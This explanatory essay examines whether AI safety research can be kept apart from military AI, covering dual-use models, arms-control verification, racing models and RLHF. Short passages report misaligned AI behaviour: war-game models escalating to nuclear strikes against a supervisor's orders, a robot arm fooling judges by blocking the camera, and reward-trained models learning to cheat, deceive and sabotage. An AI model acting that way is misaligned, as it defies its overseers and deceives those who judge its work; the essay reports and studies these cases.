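# Whether AI safety research and military AI development can be separated

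## What it would mean to keep safety research apart from military AI

AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Military AI is AI that armed forces and intelligence services build or use, from logistics software to weapons that pick their own targets. Some researchers, campaigners and employees of AI companies want to keep safety research from contributing to military AI. Others reply that this cannot or should not be done.

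The dispute is partly technical. The models that companies try to make safe are often the ones armies want to buy, and a method that makes a model more dependable for a hospital probably makes it more dependable for a military command. The rest of the dispute is political and moral, and concerns whether safety researchers who work with a military restrain it or only help it move faster.

### One model, many uses

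Much of the difficulty comes from how companies build AI today. A general-purpose model is a program that can perform many kinds of task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of making one.

Developers first gather an enormous number of examples, largely from the internet, and filter them. They then pre-train the model, which is a neural network made of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called its "weight". When the network makes a mistake on an example, the training software adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This continues for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model is trained mostly to predict the next piece of text. Developers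 don't specify which skills it should acquire. It learns grammar, chemistry and programming languages because they all help with the prediction.

Post-training then adjusts the model, using much less computing power. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, such as a large collection of medical scans. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises others. The reward can come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. Finally, they add other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests. Civilian and military versions of a model can therefore share almost everything and differ only in a late round of adjustment, or only in the contract.

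A language model uses much the same abilities to write a letter, analyse intelligence and find flaws in software: it takes in a long text, picks out what matters and produces another text. Summarising intercepted messages draws on the same ability as summarising customer complaints. Finding a flaw in a program requires reading code closely, whether the aim is to repair the flaw or break in through it. Bengio and colleagues point out that systems that write working code also help to create malware, and that systems that summarise scientific papers might help someone plan an attack. Anything with both civilian and military applications, or both protective and harmful ones, is usually called "dual-use". The problem is greatest with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because they do the most things well.

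### Safety, security and *anquan*

Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make a model's aims and behaviour match what people intend or value. Bengio and colleagues note that "people" can mean the developer, the user, a community or society at large. This choice matters a great deal in military use, because a model that does exactly what a commander wants is well aligned with the commander, though other people may find its behaviour appalling.

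AI security is the protection of AI systems, and of states, against deliberate attack or misuse. In its narrow sense, it covers measures such as preventing the theft of a model's weights. Governments increasingly say "security" where they used to say "safety", and Britain has renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

"Military AI" is no easier to define. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, count a system as military if a state's armed forces develop, operate or use it. By that definition, an ordinary chatbot becomes military AI when an army starts using it. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, focus on a much narrower category, AI-powered lethal autonomous weapons. A system belongs to this category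 if it needs machine learning to function and that machine learning contributes to targeting or the use of force, with or without human supervision. Military software that plans fuel deliveries meets the first definition but not the second. Two people can therefore agree on the facts of a company's defence contract and still disagree about whether the company does "military AI" in any sense that should worry them.

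Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Concordia AI (2024), in *The State of AI Safety in China*, explains that the Chinese phrase for "AI safety" also covers AI security, and uses "AI safety/security" where the meaning is unclear. The report makes a small separation of its own by leaving lethal autonomous weapons out of its survey to concentrate on non-military risks. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation of a Chinese national standard from a research centre at Georgetown University, renders *anquan* as "security" in the first half of the full title and as "safety" in the second. The same word appears in the Chinese for "national security", which, according to Decoding China's *Security*, an entry in a glossary of political terms, refers to protecting the Communist Party's hold on power.

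This causes misunderstandings. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge whose English version promised "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, saw in it a surprising consensus with Western developers about catastrophic risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) casts doubt on this reading, citing standards that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025 with input from ten of the signatories. The standards list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to test their models against a bank of at least 2,000 questions. A set of sample questions sold as a supplement to the standards treats democratisation in Taiwan as a threat to national unity.

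That is good evidence that *anquan* includes political control, but weaker evidence that it excludes the risks Western researchers worry about. China Media Project acknowledges that some of the 31 risks match international ones, and Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier models in the half-year to May 2024, up from six a month before that. An agreement between China and a Western state on "AI safety" would have to list the risks it covers, because the term alone does not specify them.

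### Five levels of separation

People who call for separation do not all want to separate the same thing. At least five are in play.

- *Knowledge*, meaning methods and findings. Studying why models fail in unfamiliar surroundings is ordinary safety research. It would also help an army whose targeting model, trained in forests, misidentifies vehicles in the desert, an example that Simmons-Edler and colleagues give. Once the work is published, both sides have it.
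- *Products*, meaning models and contracts. A developer can sell an army the model it sells to everyone, build a different one, or rule out certain uses in its usage policy, the part of the contract that says what customers may not do. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, complains that nothing much separates commercial models from those in military use, which makes standard controls on arms hard to apply.
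- *Institutions*, meaning who does the work and who pays. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, has proposed putting military AI research centres inside universities.
- *Law*, meaning which rules apply. Under Protocol I of the Geneva Conventions a civilian object becomes a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. Whether that exposes a university lab or a data centre whose model an army has borrowed is, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out, unclear.
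- *Strategy*, meaning whether a state pursues safety as part of winning or independently of it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, found both: plans that combine risk reduction with national competitiveness, and proposals for rivals to cooperate on safety. The difference matters because safety work can backfire in a race. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety raises the total risk, by encouraging the racers to deploy immature systems sooner.

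Whether safety research and military AI can be separated depends on which of these levels is meant, because a separation can hold at one and fail at another. A university that turns down all defence money has separated itself from the military as an institution, but if its researchers publish, there is no separation at the level of knowledge, because the military can read their work. A company can forbid weapons work in all its contracts, and its government may still count the company's lead over foreign rivals as a strategic asset.

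### Why AI is harder to tell apart than a missile

States have limited dual-use technologies before, with mixed success. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compare 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and argue that two properties explain much of this variation. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. When the two are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely to detect cheating. *Integration* is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. When it is used throughout both, close inspection reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement, and states will not accept that.

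| | Few uses | Used everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few technical obstacles to a treaty | Warships, aircraft: treaties possible, with little or restricted inspection |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel production: treaties possible, with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, modern satellites: almost no treaties |

Limits on long-range missiles were hard to agree at first. When the United States proposed a freeze in 1964, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States therefore wanted inspectors on the ground, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. American intelligence could now distinguish them from a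 distance. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed limits in the SALT negotiations.

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so civilian and military enrichment have never been easy to tell apart. States still accepted inspectors, because a visit to an enrichment plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the bottom right corner, which they call the "dead zone". A data centre looks the same from outside whether it is drafting insurance letters or ranking targets. An inspector would need to see inside the system, and if the system serves many purposes, the inspection would reveal a great deal about all of them. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but it uses the same framework, so it adds little independent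 support.

Fujimoto and Benz add a case from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Two Soviet missiles looked identical from outside, and the treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. AI has no equivalent measurement. The nearest candidate is interpretability, the attempt to understand what a network is doing by examining its internal workings, and Fujimoto and Benz judge it too immature to give evidence that all experts would accept.

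The forecast is uncertain. AI is not one of the 24 technologies, because Vaynman and Volpe leave out anything that merely enables or improves a weapon. Their claims about AI are therefore an extrapolation, though a sensible one, from drones and satellites. Their account of missiles also shows that distinguishability can change within a decade because of how states choose to deploy a technology. Governments could make military AI easier to recognise, for example by keeping it in separate facilities. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explores a technical aid, devices fitted to AI chips that check what the chips are computing. These devices might block training on dangerous biological data outside controlled sites. More speculatively, they might detect that a chip is running a military drone and lock it.

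All of this concerns one state checking on another. A company deciding whether to sell a model to an army knows who the customer is, but after the sale, military classification can hide what the army does with the model.

### What people want done about it

Simmons-Edler and colleagues make the plainest case for keeping the two apart. They want universities and companies to disclose military funding and to commit to separate staff, models, infrastructure and money for civilian and military work. Their main concern is the health of civilian science. Because the gap between civilian and military AI is "unusually small", governments have a motive to restrict what researchers publish and where they travel, and young scientists can end up on classified projects they never chose. The AI Now Institute supports a moratorium on military uses until there is rigorous evidence that the systems are safe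 enough. But it also criticises the AI safety debate for leaving out warfare and wants military systems at the centre of it, so although it objects to the products, it wants less separation between safety knowledge and military AI.

Another camp accepts that the technology can't be separated and tries to limit particular uses. Vaynman and Volpe argue that if nobody can verify what a state possesses, it makes more sense to set rules for what states do. They acknowledge that a response would then come only after the damage. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would also limit uses, by banning AI from nuclear launch decisions and banning "AI generals" that give orders to human soldiers. Someone can consistently support both separation and bans on particular uses, because the separation would apply to laboratories and the bans to armies.

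The remaining position is to combine safety research and military AI deliberately. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, want AI researchers to take a leading part in arms control, because diplomats and treaty inspectors do not yet have the tools for it and current safety methods cannot guarantee how a frontier model will behave in military use. They cite war games by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which five off-the-shelf language models played national decision-makers. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most took violent or even nuclear action in rare runs. A later study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. These were simulations with invented countries, so they are weak evidence of how often a deployed system would do the same, but they suggest that people who understand the models should be involved.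 Other advocates of combining the two fields expect authoritarian states to pursue dominance through AI, and want safety researchers to help democracies achieve it first.

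## The argument that democracies must get there first

The best-known case for combining safety research with military AI runs roughly like this.

1. Authoritarian states, above all China, want AI in order to dominate their own people and other countries.
2. A lead in the most advanced AI would give a country military superiority that its rivals could not undo.
3. A country with a comfortable lead can afford to slow down and make its systems safe, while a country in a close race cannot.
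4. So people who care about safety should help democracies to lead, and that includes working with their armed forces and intelligence services.

If this argument is right, a safety researcher who refuses to work with the military makes AI more dangerous, because the refusal shrinks the lead that lets democracies develop AI cautiously. The argument depends mostly on the claim that a lead makes AI safer. If that claim is false, there might still be good reasons to arm democracies, but they would be the ordinary reasons for a strong defence and would have little to do with AI safety.

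### Aschenbrenner and Amodei

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes this argument most bluntly. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the US-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition was about the same size, but its weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced. It destroyed Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost at least 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He thinks such a lead would work even against a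 nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles.

Aschenbrenner's argument also rests on safety, because he expects superintelligence to be hard to control. Developers might have to pause for six months at a critical moment, or move much of their computing power from making models stronger to alignment research. A country two years ahead could do that, but one only two months ahead would almost certainly press on for fear that its rival would build superintelligence first. Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty fanciful, since either side could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it. Once it is clear who will win, he would have the United States offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for rules on safety and proliferation.

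Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took a similar position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He described an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment away from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the civilian benefits to countries that support it. As more countries joined, he argued, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better to stop competing than to continue.

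Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, explains how the lead would improve safety. Denying China chips could hold it back for a few years, but probably no longer, because China will eventually make its own. Democracies could use that time to build powerful AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead.

In the 2026 essay, Amodei also warns about democratic governments, which he ranks second among the threats, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies such as his own. Repressive governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. A drone army might need only a handful of operators, so an elected government could turn it on its own citizens. Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out domestic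 mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and wants great caution over fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic later fought the Pentagon in court after a dispute over similar limits.

This makes Amodei's conclusion much weaker than Aschenbrenner's. If a democracy's own government is a serious danger, helping it to lead is wise only while the limits on that government hold. Someone outside the armed forces has to be able to check that they do, which military secrecy makes difficult.

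### Chinese and Russian aims

People who think authoritarian states want AI for dominance often quote Vladimir Putin, who told Russian schoolchildren on 1 September 2017 that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." In the same talk, he said that nobody should have a monopoly on AI and that if Russia took the lead, it would share its knowledge with the world, as it does with nuclear technology. A talk to schoolchildren is poor evidence of Russian policy in either direction. No Russian developer is near the frontier, so the argument depends on China.

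In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the plan concerns industry, research and public services, and it includes safety rules and ethical standards. It also calls for military-civil fusion, the policy of moving technology and expertise between civilian organisations and the armed forces, and mentions uses such as command decisions and war-gaming. OpenAI cited the same date in a 2025 submission to the US government, warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri 2025). However, many governments plan to lead the world in innovation, and such a plan falls short of a plan to dominate the world.

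Military contracts are better evidence than plans, because they cost money. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), researchers at CSET examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese armed forces published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and their research institutes were still the leading suppliers, but many private firms and civilian universities also won contracts. By contrast, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, asserts in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) that the companies developing China's most advanced models are all civilian and have little or no connection to the military. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and a small contractor can build a military product on a civilian model without dealing with the company that trained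 it.

China's armed forces want AI and are buying it, as America's are, but it is much less clear that China is racing to build superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the evidence for such a race is thin and that the story owes more to American politics and companies than to Chinese behaviour. Aschenbrenner himself wrote in 2024 of what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up" to advanced AI, and admitted that he did not know its intentions. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still judge that China does not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The plainest declarations of a race that they quote are American: President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a 2024 recommendation, from a commission that advises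 Congress, for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to acquire AI that matches humans in every area.

The Chinese government says that no country should race for superiority. In a 2021 paper for the United Nations, it urged states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative objects to exclusive blocs and technological barriers. These statements deserve less weight than the contracts, because the government gave up nothing by making them and a rule against superiority benefits whichever country is behind.

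Amodei can accept nearly all of this, because his concern about China doesn't depend on it racing to build superintelligence. He worries because China combines strong AI companies, an autocratic government and a surveillance state that has already used AI against the Uyghurs. But if China isn't racing, the democracies' hurry is harder to justify. If they are ahead, they already have time to be careful, and they may lose it by starting a race.

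### How long a lead would last

A lead isn't worth much unless it survives copying, theft and countermeasures. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. This figure may understate the real gap, because test scores are a rough guide to military power and companies keep some of their strongest models private. Even so, the narrowing is hard to reconcile with a two-year buffer.

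Aschenbrenner is more pessimistic about the theft of AI secrets than most of his critics. He thinks China could easily infiltrate American laboratories, and that someone could pass on the essential recipe for a frontier model in a one-hour call. He proposes locking down the laboratories. But Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, one of the works that Hatz reviews, describes how Soviet spies got through the project's security. Ord concludes that even if AI developers matched the secrecy of Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving very little time for work on safety.

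Whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state is also disputed. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that even a superintelligent attacker would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that could protect submarines and missiles. Amodei thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that view, though he doesn't claim to know it is wrong.

The best reply to all these doubts is that AI may come to improve itself. If each generation of models designs the next, whoever is ahead could pull further ahead, and a lead of months might become permanent before the ideas leaked. Lasting superiority therefore depends on whether AI improves itself faster than the ideas spread, and nobody has measured either speed well enough to say.

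### A model in which a lead buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show when a lead that lasts would make anyone safer. The model uses three quantities to describe several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

- *Capability* is how good a team is at building AI.
- *Safety level*, written *s*, is how many precautions the team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
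- *Enmity*, written *e*, is how much a team minds a rival's success. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins. At *e* = 1 it regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster.

Now suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the nearest rival by an amount *D*. The leader would like to be as safe as possible without losing. If it chooses safety level *s*, the rival can overtake it only by dropping to a safety level just below *s* − *D*. The rival would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − *D*, and since it values success at 1, the gamble is worth *s* − *D* to it. If it holds back instead, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the rival. So the rival will cut its precautions and race whenever

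*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of at most *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is 1 or more. This is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity is halved, it can maintain 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. In the second case, the rival could win by dropping its own safety level to 0.3, a gamble worth 0.3 to it. If it holds back, it gets a 60% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5, which is also worth 0.3, so it gains nothing by racing.

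| Enmity | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.1 | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 0% |

The model supports the claim that a larger lead lets the leader take more safety precautions. But enmity matters just as much as the size of the lead, and policies that increase one can increase the other. If export controls and a military build-up widen the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the safety level the leader can sustain falls from 0.6 to 0.5. A disaster then becomes more likely, even though the lead has grown.

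Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but in their derivation only the rival's enmity limits how cautious the leader can be. On this model, if America leads, how cautious it can be depends on how much the Chinese government dreads an American victory. An open bid for military superiority would presumably increase that dread. Aschenbrenner's offer of non-interference and Amodei's offer to share the benefits would reduce it if China believed them.

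The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a precedent for such disbelief. In it, the United States proposed that an international body control dangerous nuclear activities. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues believe that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. Aschenbrenner cites the nuclear non-proliferation regime as proof that a country can lead first and set the rules afterwards, but if Boudreaux and colleagues are right, the rules became possible because the United States had lost its lead.

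With maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, the model also gives an average risk of disaster of 70% for two teams and 85% for five, because the gap between the best two teams is smaller in a larger field. The risk for two teams would fall to 55% if neither knew anything about anyone's capability, including its own.

These percentages should not be read as forecasts, because they come from a simplified model. In the model, there is one race with one winner, and a team that is far enough ahead can always achieve complete safety. The leader also uses its whole lead for precautions, whereas a real government might use it to build more weapons. Finally, the leader is a single team, whereas America's lead belongs to several competing companies, and a company that is two years ahead of China may be only two weeks ahead of its nearest American rival.

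### Safer or only faster

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, examines rivalry between companies. In the paper, three laboratories pass through a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its computing power between serving customers, research into stronger models and safety research. Safety knowledge accumulates and lowers the danger of every later model, so time is valuable. But each laboratory gains the whole benefit of arriving earlier and bears only part of the danger that its speed adds.

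In Gan's model, when the laboratories race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that sets the same share of research for all of them, it lasts 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. Gan took the racing figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are assumptions, not predictions of the model. The comparison between policies is more informative, although the size of the difference also depends on the assumptions.

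In Gan's analysis, requiring every laboratory in a race to put 25% of its computing power into safety, five times the usual 5%, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. That is a real improvement, but still far above the 4.1% under the common rule. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so five times the computing power makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast, whereas the common rule gives the laboratories nearly four times as long to learn. In addition, three quarters of the danger in a full-speed takeoff falls in its last three months, when there is hardly any time left to apply the findings.

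This is a problem for Amodei's buffer. A lead over China gives American companies time but doesn't make them use it. Gan finds that when one laboratory slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way, so a lone slowdown achieves much less than a rule that binds everybody. Amodei recognises the problem and wants a common legal framework for companies in democracies, but he reports that American policymakers have largely rejected even milder proposals. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model it leaves the race as fast as before.

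Between states, better safety knowledge may even backfire. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states will deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. In the model, a state that is behind will hold off unless it catches up, as long as the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable. This result favours having a lead, but it can change when hostility is high. According to Hatz, closely matched rivals are especially dangerous in this model. As mentioned earlier, investment in safety can also raise the total risk, because a state that has less to fear from a disaster has less reason to wait.

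Fudenberg and Koh (2026), whose work Gan summarises, reach a related result: two firms that share the risk of a disaster can go on racing for ever when the risk is low, but not when it is high. By that logic, safety research might lower the risk and so prolong a race that fear would otherwise have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, which is hard to reconcile with the advantage of ignorance in the 2013 model. The effect of secrecy evidently depends on how one models the race.

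None of these models can predict what real governments would do. But together they suggest that safety research does the most good when something, such as a binding rule or a rival too weak to catch up, stops the racers from using it to move faster. A safety researcher who joins a military programme hoping to make it safer should probably ask what would stop the racers from using the research that way.

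### Whether racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race are reasons to avoid one. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, a rival that saw the United States close to building it would have to treat the project as a threat to its survival, and might attack. Some strategists would make the threat of sabotage a deliberate policy of deterrence. If superintelligence is hard to control, rushing makes losing control more likely. And if it confers that much power, whoever runs the winning project could overthrow democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would do better by holding back together than by winning a race, so they mainly lack trust. *The AGI Entente Delusion*, by Tegmark, likewise argues that the entente strategy is against America's own security interests, regardless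 of its ethics.

Rendall and colleagues explain in more detail how a race could lead to war. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but current tests measure AI capability badly. Two governments could therefore enter a crisis each believing it would win. One of them might not know that the other had already broken into its networks. Even if a disarming first strike were impossible, the fear of one could make leaders quick to attack.

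The defenders of a democratic lead do not dispute most of this. Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first and sees a real chance of world war. Amodei writes that taking time over safety is in tension with staying ahead of authoritarian states, and he too fears tyranny at home. They answer that the alternative is worse. Amodei argues that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that there is no way to enforce an agreement for them to stop too.

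That reply assumes that China would keep racing alone. The evidence for this is weak, though nobody can rule it out. The reply may also overstate the need for enforcement. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022) models a self-enforcing pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. When the rewards of being first are high, this can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is moderate. That counts against Aschenbrenner's plan to wait until victory is certain before offering terms, although he has in mind a settlement that the winner largely dictates.

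Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri argues that leads do not last, that well-designed rules often help innovation, and that deregulation harms security by making disinformation, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI more likely. The claim about innovation is the weakest. Much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation, which is only loosely comparable to AI regulation. Also, in Gan's model, the rule that prevents catastrophe does so by slowing the laboratories down, so a government that wants that protection may have to accept the delay.

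Abiri's criticism also doesn't apply to everyone who wants democracies to lead. Amodei favours transparency laws and would like more regulation than the United States has. The criticism applies better to politicians and companies that cite China as a reason to have no regulation. But people who make an argument don't control how others use it, and Triolo thinks talk of a race has become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He recalls that Amodei warned in 2017 of a race between the United States and China "that can create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". Amodei could fairly answer that powerful AI was a distant prospect then and that somebody will now build it whatever he does. The danger he described remains, though, and by his own account it is much closer.

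Someone can accept every premise of this argument without accepting the whole conclusion. The buffer in Amodei's essay comes from keeping chips and chip-making equipment out of China, and Aschenbrenner's most urgent demand is that laboratories protect their secrets. Neither measure requires a safety researcher to work on military AI or a company to sell its models to the Pentagon. Aschenbrenner and Amodei give a separate reason for doing these things, that democracies must turn their lead into armed strength to deter or defeat autocracies. That may be a good reason, but it is about defence, and the claim that a lead buys time for safety does not support it.

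## Training from human feedback, a safety method with military value

A safety researcher can help an army without working for it by publishing a method that its suppliers later use. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is probably the best example. Researchers who worried about misaligned AI made it practical, companies adopted it because it improved their products, and armed forces now want the models trained with it.

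### How the method works

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one down. Someone who wants a robot to scramble an egg could reward a measurable sign of success, but the robot might learn to produce that sign without scrambling the egg. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) connected this difficulty with the wider worry that AI systems would pursue objectives that differ from human values. The paper, by a team from OpenAI and DeepMind that included Dario Amodei, proposed learning the reward from people's judgements.

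Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and chose the better clip. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. It gives each clip a score, and if the scores are *a* and *b*, it predicts that a person will prefer the first clip with probability

exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)).

If two behaviors have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person will choose a given one is 50%. If one leads by a point, its chance is 73%. When people choose differently from the prediction, training adjusts the reward model's scores. Meanwhile, the robot learns to behave in ways that score highly. People had to judge less than 1% of what the robot did, and it learned to do a backflip with about an hour of their time.

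Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They made the resulting model, InstructGPT, in three steps.

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The model wrote several answers to each request, the contractors ranked the answers, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
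3. The model answered some 31,000 more requests. The reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Tuning the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

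The small model was better than the large one at doing what people asked, though it had no more knowledge. On a few standard tests of reading and translation, the tuned models did worse than GPT-3, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They recovered most of it by mixing some of the original training back in. Still, a program that follows instructions is considerably more useful to a military staff than one that only continues a text.

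RLHF rewards what looks good to the people judging, a weakness that matters in any dangerous setting. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from CNAS, a US defence think tank, describes a robot arm that was supposed to learn to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to place itself between the object and the camera, which made the judges think it had succeeded.

Developers have since changed the method considerably. Many get some of their comparisons from another AI model, and some train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The larger change, which CNAS dates to late 2024, is that developers train models heavily on tasks such as mathematics problems and programming, with a reward for success. This has made models much more capable, but it has also increased the incentive to cheat, because the training reinforces any trick that earns the reward. CNAS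 cites experiments in which models that learned to cheat became more prone to deception and sabotage elsewhere.

### Capability externalities

A capability externality is an improvement in a model's abilities that is a side effect of research meant to make it safer. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes several ways this happens. The simplest is that safety research can raise revenue. RLHF made GPT-4 more useful, so customers were willing to pay more for it, and OpenAI had more to spend on the next model. Success also draws in competitors. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly declared a "code red" after the release of ChatGPT.

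Findings from safety research can also make models more capable. Guest and colleagues cite a project that enabled models to handle longer texts. Its researchers wrote that the project "would not have been possible" without ideas from interpretability. The ability to handle longer texts is useful to intelligence analysts as well as lawyers.

How much difference this made depends on what would have happened otherwise. Companies badly wanted models that followed instructions and would presumably have found some way to get them. Guest and colleagues similarly argue that incidental findings may add little when so many people are deliberately trying to build stronger models.

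In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether the benchmarks that safety researchers use measure anything beyond general capability. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then combined each model's results into one capability score, weighting the tests to separate the models as much as possible. This score captured about 71% of the variation in results. They then compared the models' ranking by capability score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

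| What the benchmark rewards | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round refusals | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Not repeating the user's opinions back | Sycophancy | −67% |
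| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

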